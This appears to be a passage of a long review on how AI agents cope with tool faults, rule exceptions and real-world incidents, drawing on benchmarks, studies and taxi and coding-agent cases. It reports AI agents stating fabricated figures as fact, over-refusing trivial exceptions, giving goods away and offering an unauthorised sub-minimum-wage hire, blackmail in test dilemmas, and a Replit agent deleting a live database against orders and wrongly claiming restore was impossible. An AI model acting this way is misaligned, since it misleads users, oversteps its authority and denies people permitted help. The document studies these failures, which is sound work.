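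*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) found the same pattern in a wider range of work. The benchmark has 382 tasks in 100 professional settings, including emergency triage, factory scheduling and property valuation. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the tools by writing their responses. In the versions with faults, it returns errors or incomplete data at two points in the task, for two calls in a row each time. All the faults are temporary, so an agent that keeps retrying will eventually get good data.

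| Model | No faults | Explicit faults | Implicit faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% |
| Average of nine models | 67.5% | 62.6% | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.4 points lower with explicit faults and 17.6 points lower with implicit ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher with explicit faults than with none, probably by chance.

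In one task, the agent had to check whether the income from a building with 15 flats was at least 1.20 times the loan payments, as the lender required. The tool returned records for only two flats, with no error message. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the gap, called the tool again, received all 15 records and calculated a ratio of 1.19, just below the minimum. Kimi K2.5 also called the tool again, but the fault was still active and it received the same two records. It then assumed that the other 13 flats were like those two, calculated a ratio of 1.72 and reported that the building passed.

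Kimi K2.5 had detected the problem and identified the missing data, but it continued in a bad way. The comparison also involved some luck, because Claude Opus 4.6 had made several calls at once and the fault had ended by the time it repeated the request. Hu and colleagues found that longer faults did more damage. When they mixed explicit and implicit faults, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 67.8% with faults lasting one call to 57.9% with faults lasting four.

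Using a model to simulate the tools adds another source of error. When GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, it invented hospital rooms, left a qualified employee off a list and rejected a product return under a rule that wasn't in the task. With no deliberate faults, the average success rate across eight agents was 29.3%, compared with 67.9% under Gemini 3 Flash. The agents' ranking was more stable with Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator, which preserved the order of 24 of the 28 pairs of agents. Differences between conditions that use the same simulator are therefore more meaningful than the exact scores.

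### Wrong answers that look right

In these benchmarks, a wrong answer and an honest report of failure can both count as failures, although the two have very different consequences. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) counted them separately, testing Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2,100 runs with faults in files, databases and other tools.

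| What the tool did | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Refused permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

An explicit fault was therefore not always easier to overcome. Agents found a correct answer far less often after a refusal than after receiving partial data, but after a refusal they usually admitted that they had failed. With partial data, one agent added up half the rows in a file and reported the sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The true figure was $48,750, but a person reading the answer would have no reason to check it.

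In Kaynar and colleagues' analysis, the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in whether an agent stated a wrong answer as fact, and the choice of model explained 3.8%, so most of the variation had other sources. This supports only a weak version of their conclusion that the type of fault matters more than the model. DeepSeek-V4 stated a wrong answer as fact in 5.5% of runs, compared with 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, although the two gave correct answers at similar rates.

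Agents can also encounter a fault at different points in a task, which makes their performance harder to compare. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving every agent the same partly completed e-commerce task. One value in the task's history is either correct, wrong but plausible, or replaced by an error message. In one example, a customer mainly watches videos about local football, but a tool reports an interest in blockchain because one of the videos mentioned it. Unlike a negative price, this error doesn't contradict common sense.

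Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, plausible wrong values cut success roughly in half, more than error messages did. Agents often failed to notice the wrong value. Those that noticed didn't always request it again, and those that obtained the correct value didn't always use it in their final answer. The design may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because agents inherit work they didn't do and might trust it more than their own. But the results confirm that plausible wrong values are still harder to handle than error messages when every agent meets the same fault at the same moment. As a related check, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares each model's faulty runs with its own fault-free runs, so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for an effect of the fault.

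### What the three main experiments agree on

AGNI, ToolMaze and OccuBench all found that average success falls when the goal stays the same but one condition behind the plan fails. The two that separated explicit from implicit faults found that implicit ones reduced success more. In all three, some models that scored similarly under normal conditions scored very differently when something went wrong, so an organisation can't choose the more adaptable agent from ordinary test results alone.

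The size of the fall varies widely between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell 64.5 points under implicit transient faults in ToolMaze, but only 9.2 points under implicit faults in OccuBench. ToolMaze corrupts values that later steps need, while OccuBench places its faults at random, where some may do no harm. The prompts, tasks and scoring differ too. For the shop, the likely harm from a bad response therefore depends heavily on where it occurs. An incomplete list of old alerts may not matter, but a false report that the backup is complete can ruin the repair.

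None of the three tested the models that led the HANDBOOK.md benchmark in November 2026, so the current gaps may be smaller. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gives some evidence of progress on explicit faults. Gupta's agents worked with files and issues in a private copy of GitLab's software while some of their tools returned errors. Two models, which Gupta calls Sol and Claude, already completed the tasks where recovery was possible, while the older GPT-4o mini improved with a revised recovery policy.

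In Gupta's main comparison, advice on recovering from errors changed success by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 points relative to a neutral reminder. The last two figures are inconclusive because some results were missing. ToolMaze did not compare its warning with a neutral reminder, so some of the warning's benefit may have come from prompting the agent to take more care rather than from the advice itself. Gupta's prompt also supplied the text that the agent had to write, so the tasks tested execution.

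## Do models know when a rule should give way?

Following a rule can give a bad result even when every step works. This would happen if the online shop's agent restored the 23-hour-old backup to repair forty rows. To do better, the agent has to recognize that following the rule here would defeat the rule's purpose, and judge that it is allowed to depart from the rule. When short questions gave models from 2025 and earlier such a choice, they usually followed the rule. But some models from the same period gave away goods when customers kept asking.

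### One cent over the limit

DiSorbo and colleagues wrote ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has told you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs more. Each scenario had six versions, for 60 conditions in all. In the flour scenario, the price ranged from $25 down to $10.01.

In December 2024, 303 people in the US answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so each version got about 50 answers. They chose yes or no and then explained why. Most of them made an exception when the case only just broke the rule or when following it seemed unfair:

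| Rule | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at red lights | Someone ahead has fainted, and there are no other cars | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less | The family has $151 | 79.1% |
| Accept returned shirts only in their original condition | The shirt was torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
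| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The 13 models mostly refused, and did so about as often when the flour was one cent over the limit as when it was fifteen dollars over. One OpenAI model refused to take back the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition, which was true, but the model ignored that the shirt was already torn when the customer received it.

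People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) in all 60 conditions. They refused significantly less often than Claude (Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5) in 58 conditions, Meta's Llama (3.2, 4 Maverick and 4 Scout) in 55 and Gemini (2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite) in 48. Gemini's models were therefore the most flexible. Small samples make differences harder to detect, but sample size doesn't seem to explain Gemini's result, because the Gemini models gave 75 answers per condition and the Claude models only 30.

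### Prompts, reasoning and training

DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways to make the models more flexible. First, they told four of the models to decide by an ethical theory: consequentialism, which judges an act by its results; deontology, which judges it by duties; or virtue ethics, which judges it by the character it expresses. GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under all three, though its reasons changed. Under consequentialism, it predicted that the friend might be upset about the budget, and under virtue ethics, it praised trustworthiness.

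Making GPT-4o-mini write out its moral reasoning step by step slightly narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6. The number of conditions with a significant difference fell from 60 to 51, but that exaggerates the benefit, because the step-by-step test used only 10 requests per condition instead of 1,000, and real differences are easier to miss in a small sample.

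Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples, worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained separate copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to a single scenario. Some copies learned from the bare yes or no, and others also got the explanations, which made the average example about 18 words long. The table gives the average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points:

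| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Yes or no with an explanation | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| With an explanation, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical. Their GPT-4o results support this, since training on 50 answers with explanations brought the model closer to people's answers than training on 303 without. Their Gemini results don't, because Gemini came closer to people when trained on answers alone. The GPT-4o results also cover only four or five of the ten scenarios, because OpenAI's training service rejected the other sets of examples, apparently as possible violations of its usage policies.

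The last row matters most for unanticipated cases, because copies that had practised on one scenario also moved closer to people's decisions on the other nine. They could have done this just by saying yes more often, so DiSorbo and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's after shuffling the six versions of each scenario into every possible order. No shuffled order matched as well as the true one, so the models had learned something about how much a violation matters.

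This transfer is still modest, because every scenario has the same form, with one stated rule, one stated complication and a direct question. Gemini came closer on unfamiliar scenarios than on those it had trained on, an odd result that suggests differences of a few points mean little here.

### Is the majority right?

The study measures whether models agree with ordinary Americans, not whether the models make good decisions. Its participants lost nothing by being generous, because the company and its money were imaginary. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might follow policy more closely, and that strictness may be better where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people.

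Matching people's refusal rate is also a strange goal for a single agent. To match it, an agent would have to accept 72.7% of identical torn shirts, chosen at random, and refuse the rest. If it accepted every torn shirt instead, it would treat customers alike and make the choice most people made, but it would score 27.3 points away from people on the study's measure.

The scenarios also don't say whether the person answering may make exceptions. Most people in the study would have given food stamps to the family with $151, but a real welfare officer may have no power to waive an income limit. An agent without that power is right to refuse, even when the case is sympathetic.

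The answer format also excluded asking, which is the obvious response to some scenarios. Someone buying flour for a friend could phone the friend. In one answer, GPT-4o proposed leaving the flour and telling the friend about the price, which is close to asking. DiSorbo and colleagues scored each answer by its first word, so this one counted as a plain refusal.

The flour result survives most of these objections. The buyer is doing a favour, spending a cent over the limit harms nobody, and nearly everyone agreed on the answer. A model that refuses has treated the limit as more important than the cake the money was for. But the model was told about the conflict in the question. The shop's agent would have to notice for itself that a routine restore was about to erase 23 hours of orders, and a model that makes sensible exceptions when asked could still miss that.

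### Telling a model to look for the purpose

Fine-tuning takes data and money, so Khan looked for a prompt that would do the same job. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, gave GPT-4o a procedure for deciding whether to follow a rule:

1. Separate the user's goal from the rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, which protects safety, security, law or ethics, or as a soft guideline, such as a preference or a budget.
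3. Compare the harm from following the rule with the harm from breaking it.
4. Decide, and justify the decision.

Khan wrote 20 scenarios and chose an answer to each in advance. GPT-4o gave the chosen answer in 19 of them with this prompt, 16 with an ordinary question and 15 when told to think step by step. In one scenario, a laptop for a new employee cost $1,501.50 and the budget was $1,500. GPT-4o refused to buy it until given this prompt, then bought it because a delay would cost the company more than $1.50.

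A lead of three scenarios could be luck. Khan also wrote both the prompt and the answers, so the test may favour Khan's view of which rules are flexible. GPT-4o's score of 16 out of 20 with an ordinary question is hard to reconcile with the near-uniform refusals that DiSorbo and colleagues got from the same model. How rigid a model appears evidently depends a lot on the scenarios chosen.

With the prompt, GPT-4o missed only one scenario, in which a user asked a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. The official answer, set by Khan, was yes, but GPT-4o classified the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint and refused. Khan calls the refusal a better answer than the official one. If that is true, the official answers are a doubtful standard for the other 19 scenarios too.

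The laptop case has a similar problem. GPT-4o described the budget as strict and then reclassified it as a guideline. Some companies do have strict limits, perhaps because an auditor checks them, and this prompt would let the agent override them. An organisation can avoid this by marking each rule as firm or flexible, so that the model has to judge only the flexible ones.

### Customers who kept asking

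An agent that bends rules too easily can do as much damage as one that never bends them. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and used the office messaging system to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

The employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it then let many other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost, and the shop lost money.

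Good advice had only a brief effect. One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and revised instructions. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, partly to stop the giveaways. The manager declared that it had to approve every financial decision and that no price could fall below a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half.

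But some of the leniency moved to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. With either one, the shop gave up the whole price of an item, whereas with a discount it would have given up only part. The manager rejected more than a hundred requests for generous treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

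One of Anthropic's most useful changes was a procedure requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Customers then got higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic, and the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. The model, tools and prompts all changed during the experiment, and employees grew tired of haggling, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the procedure.

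The agents also needed to be stricter than their instructions in cases the instructions did not cover. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. The shopkeeper also had no authority to hire anyone.

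Claude Sonnet 4 was used in both the exceptions study and the second phase of the shop. The Claude models refused exceptions more often than people in nearly every condition of the study, while the shop's manager granted most requests. So a model doesn't have a single level of strictness that a developer can turn up or down. The study gave the model a clear rule and a single question, whereas the shop's customers could keep arguing for weeks. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

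More recent models may also do too much without being asked. In November 2026 some users complained that Claude was quietly sabotaging their projects, particularly in machine learning. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) suggests that a model's initiative can look like sabotage to the user. But these complaints are weak evidence about rule-bending, because Anthropic had deliberately limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research, which could also have disappointed users.

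### When an exception is worth making

A short calculation shows why neither strictness nor leniency is right everywhere. Let p be the probability that an exception is justified. Refusing a justified exception does harm B, and granting an unjustified one does harm C. Granting has the lower expected harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

grant the exception if p > C ÷ (B + C)

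For the flour, C is a cent and perhaps a little annoyance, so even a small chance that the friend would approve is enough. The agent should be almost certain in the smoke detector case, because C could be a death. The formula gives a reason for Khan's distinction between hard and soft rules, but it also shows that the distinction is one of degree.

Suppose the online shop loses $30 in goodwill when it wrongly refuses a refund and $10 when it wrongly grants one. Its threshold for granting a request is then a 25% chance that the request is justified (10 ÷ 40). If 60 of every 100 requests outside the policy are justified, granting them all saves $1,800 (60 × $30) and loses $400 (40 × $10), a net benefit of $1,400 compared with refusing them all.

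That benefit may not last, because customers learn what works. If only 20 of every 100 requests are then justified, the same generosity saves $600 and wastes $800, for a net loss of $200. The agent's own decisions would have caused this distribution shift. Something like it happened in Anthropic's office, where customers used discounts given to others to argue for their own. A test that presents each request in isolation can't detect this effect.

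The threshold also depends on what the agent can undo. If the shop's agent copies the damaged database to a separate disk before it edits the forty rows, a mistake does much less harm, and the exception is easier to justify.

### Rules and reasons

A developer who wants a model to make good exceptions to rules can write more rules or teach the model what the rules are for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly takes the second approach. It describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Unlike an earlier version, which listed separate principles, it explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

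Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) makes the familiar argument that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations, so the company tries to develop judgment that Claude can apply in context. This describes what Anthropic intends. The constitution says that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, so evidence about unanticipated cases has to come from experiments.

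Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran some at Anthropic. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it then misbehaved. The sizes below are in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads:

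| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples that showed good behaviour without giving reasons helped little, even though they closely resembled the test, while adding reasons helped far more. The advice in the last row worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, using about 1/28 as much text, even though the model was advising a user and had no decision of its own to make. The advice also gave the best results on a broader set of checks for misaligned behaviour.

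The quality of the advice also mattered. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

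Two released models offer a comparison closer to real use. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test, but the result is what one would expect if narrow training fixes only cases like those it covers. AGNI's experiments on practical skills similarly found that practice on ordinary tasks hardly helped Qwen3-8B with changed ones.

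These experiments are good evidence that reasons can carry over to situations the training didn't include, but much weaker evidence that reasons help a model decide when to break a rule. The right answer in every dilemma was to not do something plainly wrong, so a model that refused all exceptions would pass. Some of the training even favoured strictness. To produce the best examples in the third row, Kutasov and colleagues told Claude that it was deeply opposed to deviating from established guidelines, and that it should argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. This training might well lead a model to refuse the $10.01 flour.

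A more recent post from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits with the earlier results if the methods that worked for Kutasov and colleagues are exceptions, or if they work better for blackmail than for other behaviour. The post is about research priorities and gives no success rate, but it dates from December 2026 and draws on work with newer models. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent with good general values will apply them to a case unlike those in its training.

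An agent's reasons are also harder to check than its compliance with a rule. A program can verify that an agent never priced an item below cost, but somebody has to read and assess an argument that a particular customer deserved a below-cost price. That argument may not be the real reason the agent acted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes its thinking harder to monitor.

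A persistent customer can also exploit the reason given for a rule. If the shopkeeper is told that discounts exist to keep customers happy, any unhappy customer can argue for one. A flat ban on selling below cost is easier to defend, and a payment system can enforce it whatever the agent decides.

The online shop can use both a firm rule and a flexible instruction. It can make "never erase a completed order without approval" a firm rule, because the loss may be permanent. The instruction to restore the latest backup can stay flexible and state its purpose, which is to get the shop working again with as few lost orders as possible. An agent that reads this purpose is more likely to realise that restoring a 23-hour-old backup would defeat it. If the agent doesn't realise this, the firm rule still stops the restore, provided the backup tool enforces it.

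Firm rules can also block actions they should allow. A ban on erasing orders, for example, would stop the shop from meeting a customer's lawful request to have their records deleted. So the shop should have few such rules, use them only to prevent severe or permanent harm, and name someone who can lift them.

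## What has happened when deployed systems met unforeseen cases?

In public use, a system's assumptions can fail without anyone planning it, sometimes several at once, whereas an experimenter chooses which one to break. Four incidents are documented well enough to reconstruct, three involving driverless taxis and one a coding agent. A taxi's driving software is very different from a language model with a command line, but both have to apply rules that people set in advance to situations those people did not expect.

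### A power cut in San Francisco

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals is that its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. When the software has low confidence, it may also send a request for a staff member to confirm that the car can safely go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this check early on, when it had few cars, and found that it worked in smaller outages. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

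The check depends on staff answering promptly, which they can do when requests come in at scattered times. This time a single power cut caused many cars to send requests at once. The answers came late, and some cars waited at intersections, which added to the traffic jams.

Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the Commission's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

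The city gave its own version in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments too. Together, the two filings give this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours, by the company's account. |
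| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and the city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with the company. |
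| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Suspending the service did not clear the streets, presumably because the cars already out still had to get through the same dark intersections to park or return to base. The city counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In one, a stalled car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

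A second safeguard, Waymo's telephone line for emergency services, also failed. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The line had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

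The procedure covered this case, but not at this scale. Four-way stops and requests for confirmation each worked when a few cars needed them. The procedure relied on the requests being roughly independent of one another, which they were not. The Good-Turing estimate relies on the same assumption, so it becomes unreliable when one fault sets off several alerts.

### Whether Waymo should have expected it

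Waymo described the outage in its filing as a novel challenge, but outside experts mostly disagreed. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Smith describes the conditions as unusual but foreseeable. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency plans for automated transport. Smith had also called for planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote staff. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that the company might have a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Some taxis were blocking others, so staff would have needed to free particular cars first. Waymo's account later confirmed a backlog but did not discuss the order in which staff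 answered requests.

Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a safe state. In the industry's classification, a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe condition without a person taking over, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car is closer to level 3 if it stops and waits where no human driver would.

The experts also favoured different remedies. William Riggs, an engineering professor who defended Waymo's performance, argued in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* that the jams could have cleared if the cars had had more freedom to act. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*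 (2025).

Waymo has moved towards Riggs's remedy. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but also removes a check at some of the intersections where a car would have requested one. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff had been answering "no". A new alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a way of ranking urgent problems, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

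State rules have changed too. The Department of Motor Vehicles' new regulations date from 28 April 2026, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026). They require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and they let local officials order driverless cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The California Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly. San Francisco had asked it to take up disaster planning early, but the commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, deals with matters such as airports and permits and has no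 section on the outage.

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, Waymo cars stalled again and contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo had fixed its procedure for blackouts after the previous emergency, but a tool for marking blackouts would have been little use in a holiday crowd.

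### A pull-over with someone under the car

A driverless car can do harm by pulling over as well as by stopping in the road. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise's plan for collisions was that the car would either stay where it was or move out of traffic, depending on the type of impact, to avoid causing a second crash. In its recall notice to the federal road safety regulator, Cruise said that the software had wrongly classified this impact as a side collision. Pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the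 software did not track them as part of a person.

One of the wheels was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software stopped the car because the wheel speeds no longer matched. The safeguard had detected a mechanical fault and had nothing to do with pedestrians.

In this case the procedure allowed for a suitable response, staying still, but the software did not recognise the situation that called for it. The pull-over was a fallback state, a condition designers choose to limit harm when a system cannot continue. It relied on the unstated assumption that nothing was under the car.

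Cruise updated the software on 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department found that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so the suspension was partly a response to the company's conduct after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

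### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's most serious trouble of 2026 involved cars that failed to recognise closures and kept driving. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on California's highways without paying passengers. In April 2026, a safety committee at the company began reviewing six of these failures.

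In May, a Waymo car carrying Elliot Slade reached a closed stretch of freeway. In a post quoted by SFist (2026), Slade wrote that the car accelerated through the construction trucks and that police chased it. This is one frightened passenger's account, but the Department of Motor Vehicles also says that Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May.

Waymo paused freeway rides that month, and in June it recalled all 3,871 cars that used its fifth-generation driving system. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice, which gives two possible causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, so it didn't apply a suitable rule. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. For example, a car that swerves around a slow truck is following a good rule, but the result is bad if the swerve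 takes it into a lane closed off by cones.

Nothing in Slade's account suggests that the car slowed down or asked for help. A car that has not detected a problem has nothing to trigger either response, so the safeguards that acted were the police, the committee and the recall, all outside the car. They also took time, as the committee started its review on 20 April, four weeks before the incidents that led to the pause.

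The recall lasted six weeks and included a software update for construction and emergency closures. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July that the cars were about to return. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried the next day to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

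On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the cars had kept entering work zones despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped public freeway rides in its other markets too. It stressed that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

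The June recall was Waymo's sixth. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, earlier recalls dealt with flooded roads, stopped school buses, towed vehicles, and obstacles such as chains, gates and utility poles. This looks like the heavy tail described earlier, with many kinds of rare case that come to light one at a time. Expanding the service adds more rare cases, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

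The work zones fit that pattern less well. They are all one kind of case, because the right response to a closed lane is always to stay out of it. By November Waymo had known about this kind of case for at least six months and had issued an update for it. The closures varied in appearance, so the cars needed better recognition more than another rule.

### A deleted database

The fourth incident was at least partly, and probably mainly, a failure to follow a rule. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

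The instruction covered the case exactly, so an agent that followed it would have left the database alone. Waymo's cars were already following their design when they waited for confirmation at the dark signals, so following it more closely would not have helped.

An empty query result may also have contributed to the deletion. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked after a query returned no results. If the empty result did prompt the deletion, the agent improvised when it should have stopped, after getting a result that its instructions did not explain. But the reply is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any record of what caused it.

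The ban on changes existed only as text. The agent still had permission to alter the live database, and no technical safeguard prevented it from doing so. The safeguard that worked was restoring an earlier version. The agent told Lemkin that a restore was impossible, which nearly kept him from trying, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, whether or not it follows instructions.

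There is less evidence here than for the taxis. It consists of one customer's posts and screenshots and the company's response, with no official investigation. The agent is also well over a year old, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how often a current one would ignore such an instruction.

### What incidents can and cannot show

One documented incident can prove that a failure is possible, and a good account of it can explain how it happens. The December 2025 backlog in San Francisco showed that asking a person to confirm difficult cases does not always make a system safer, although someone could reasonably have argued otherwise before then. This holds however rare such backlogs are.

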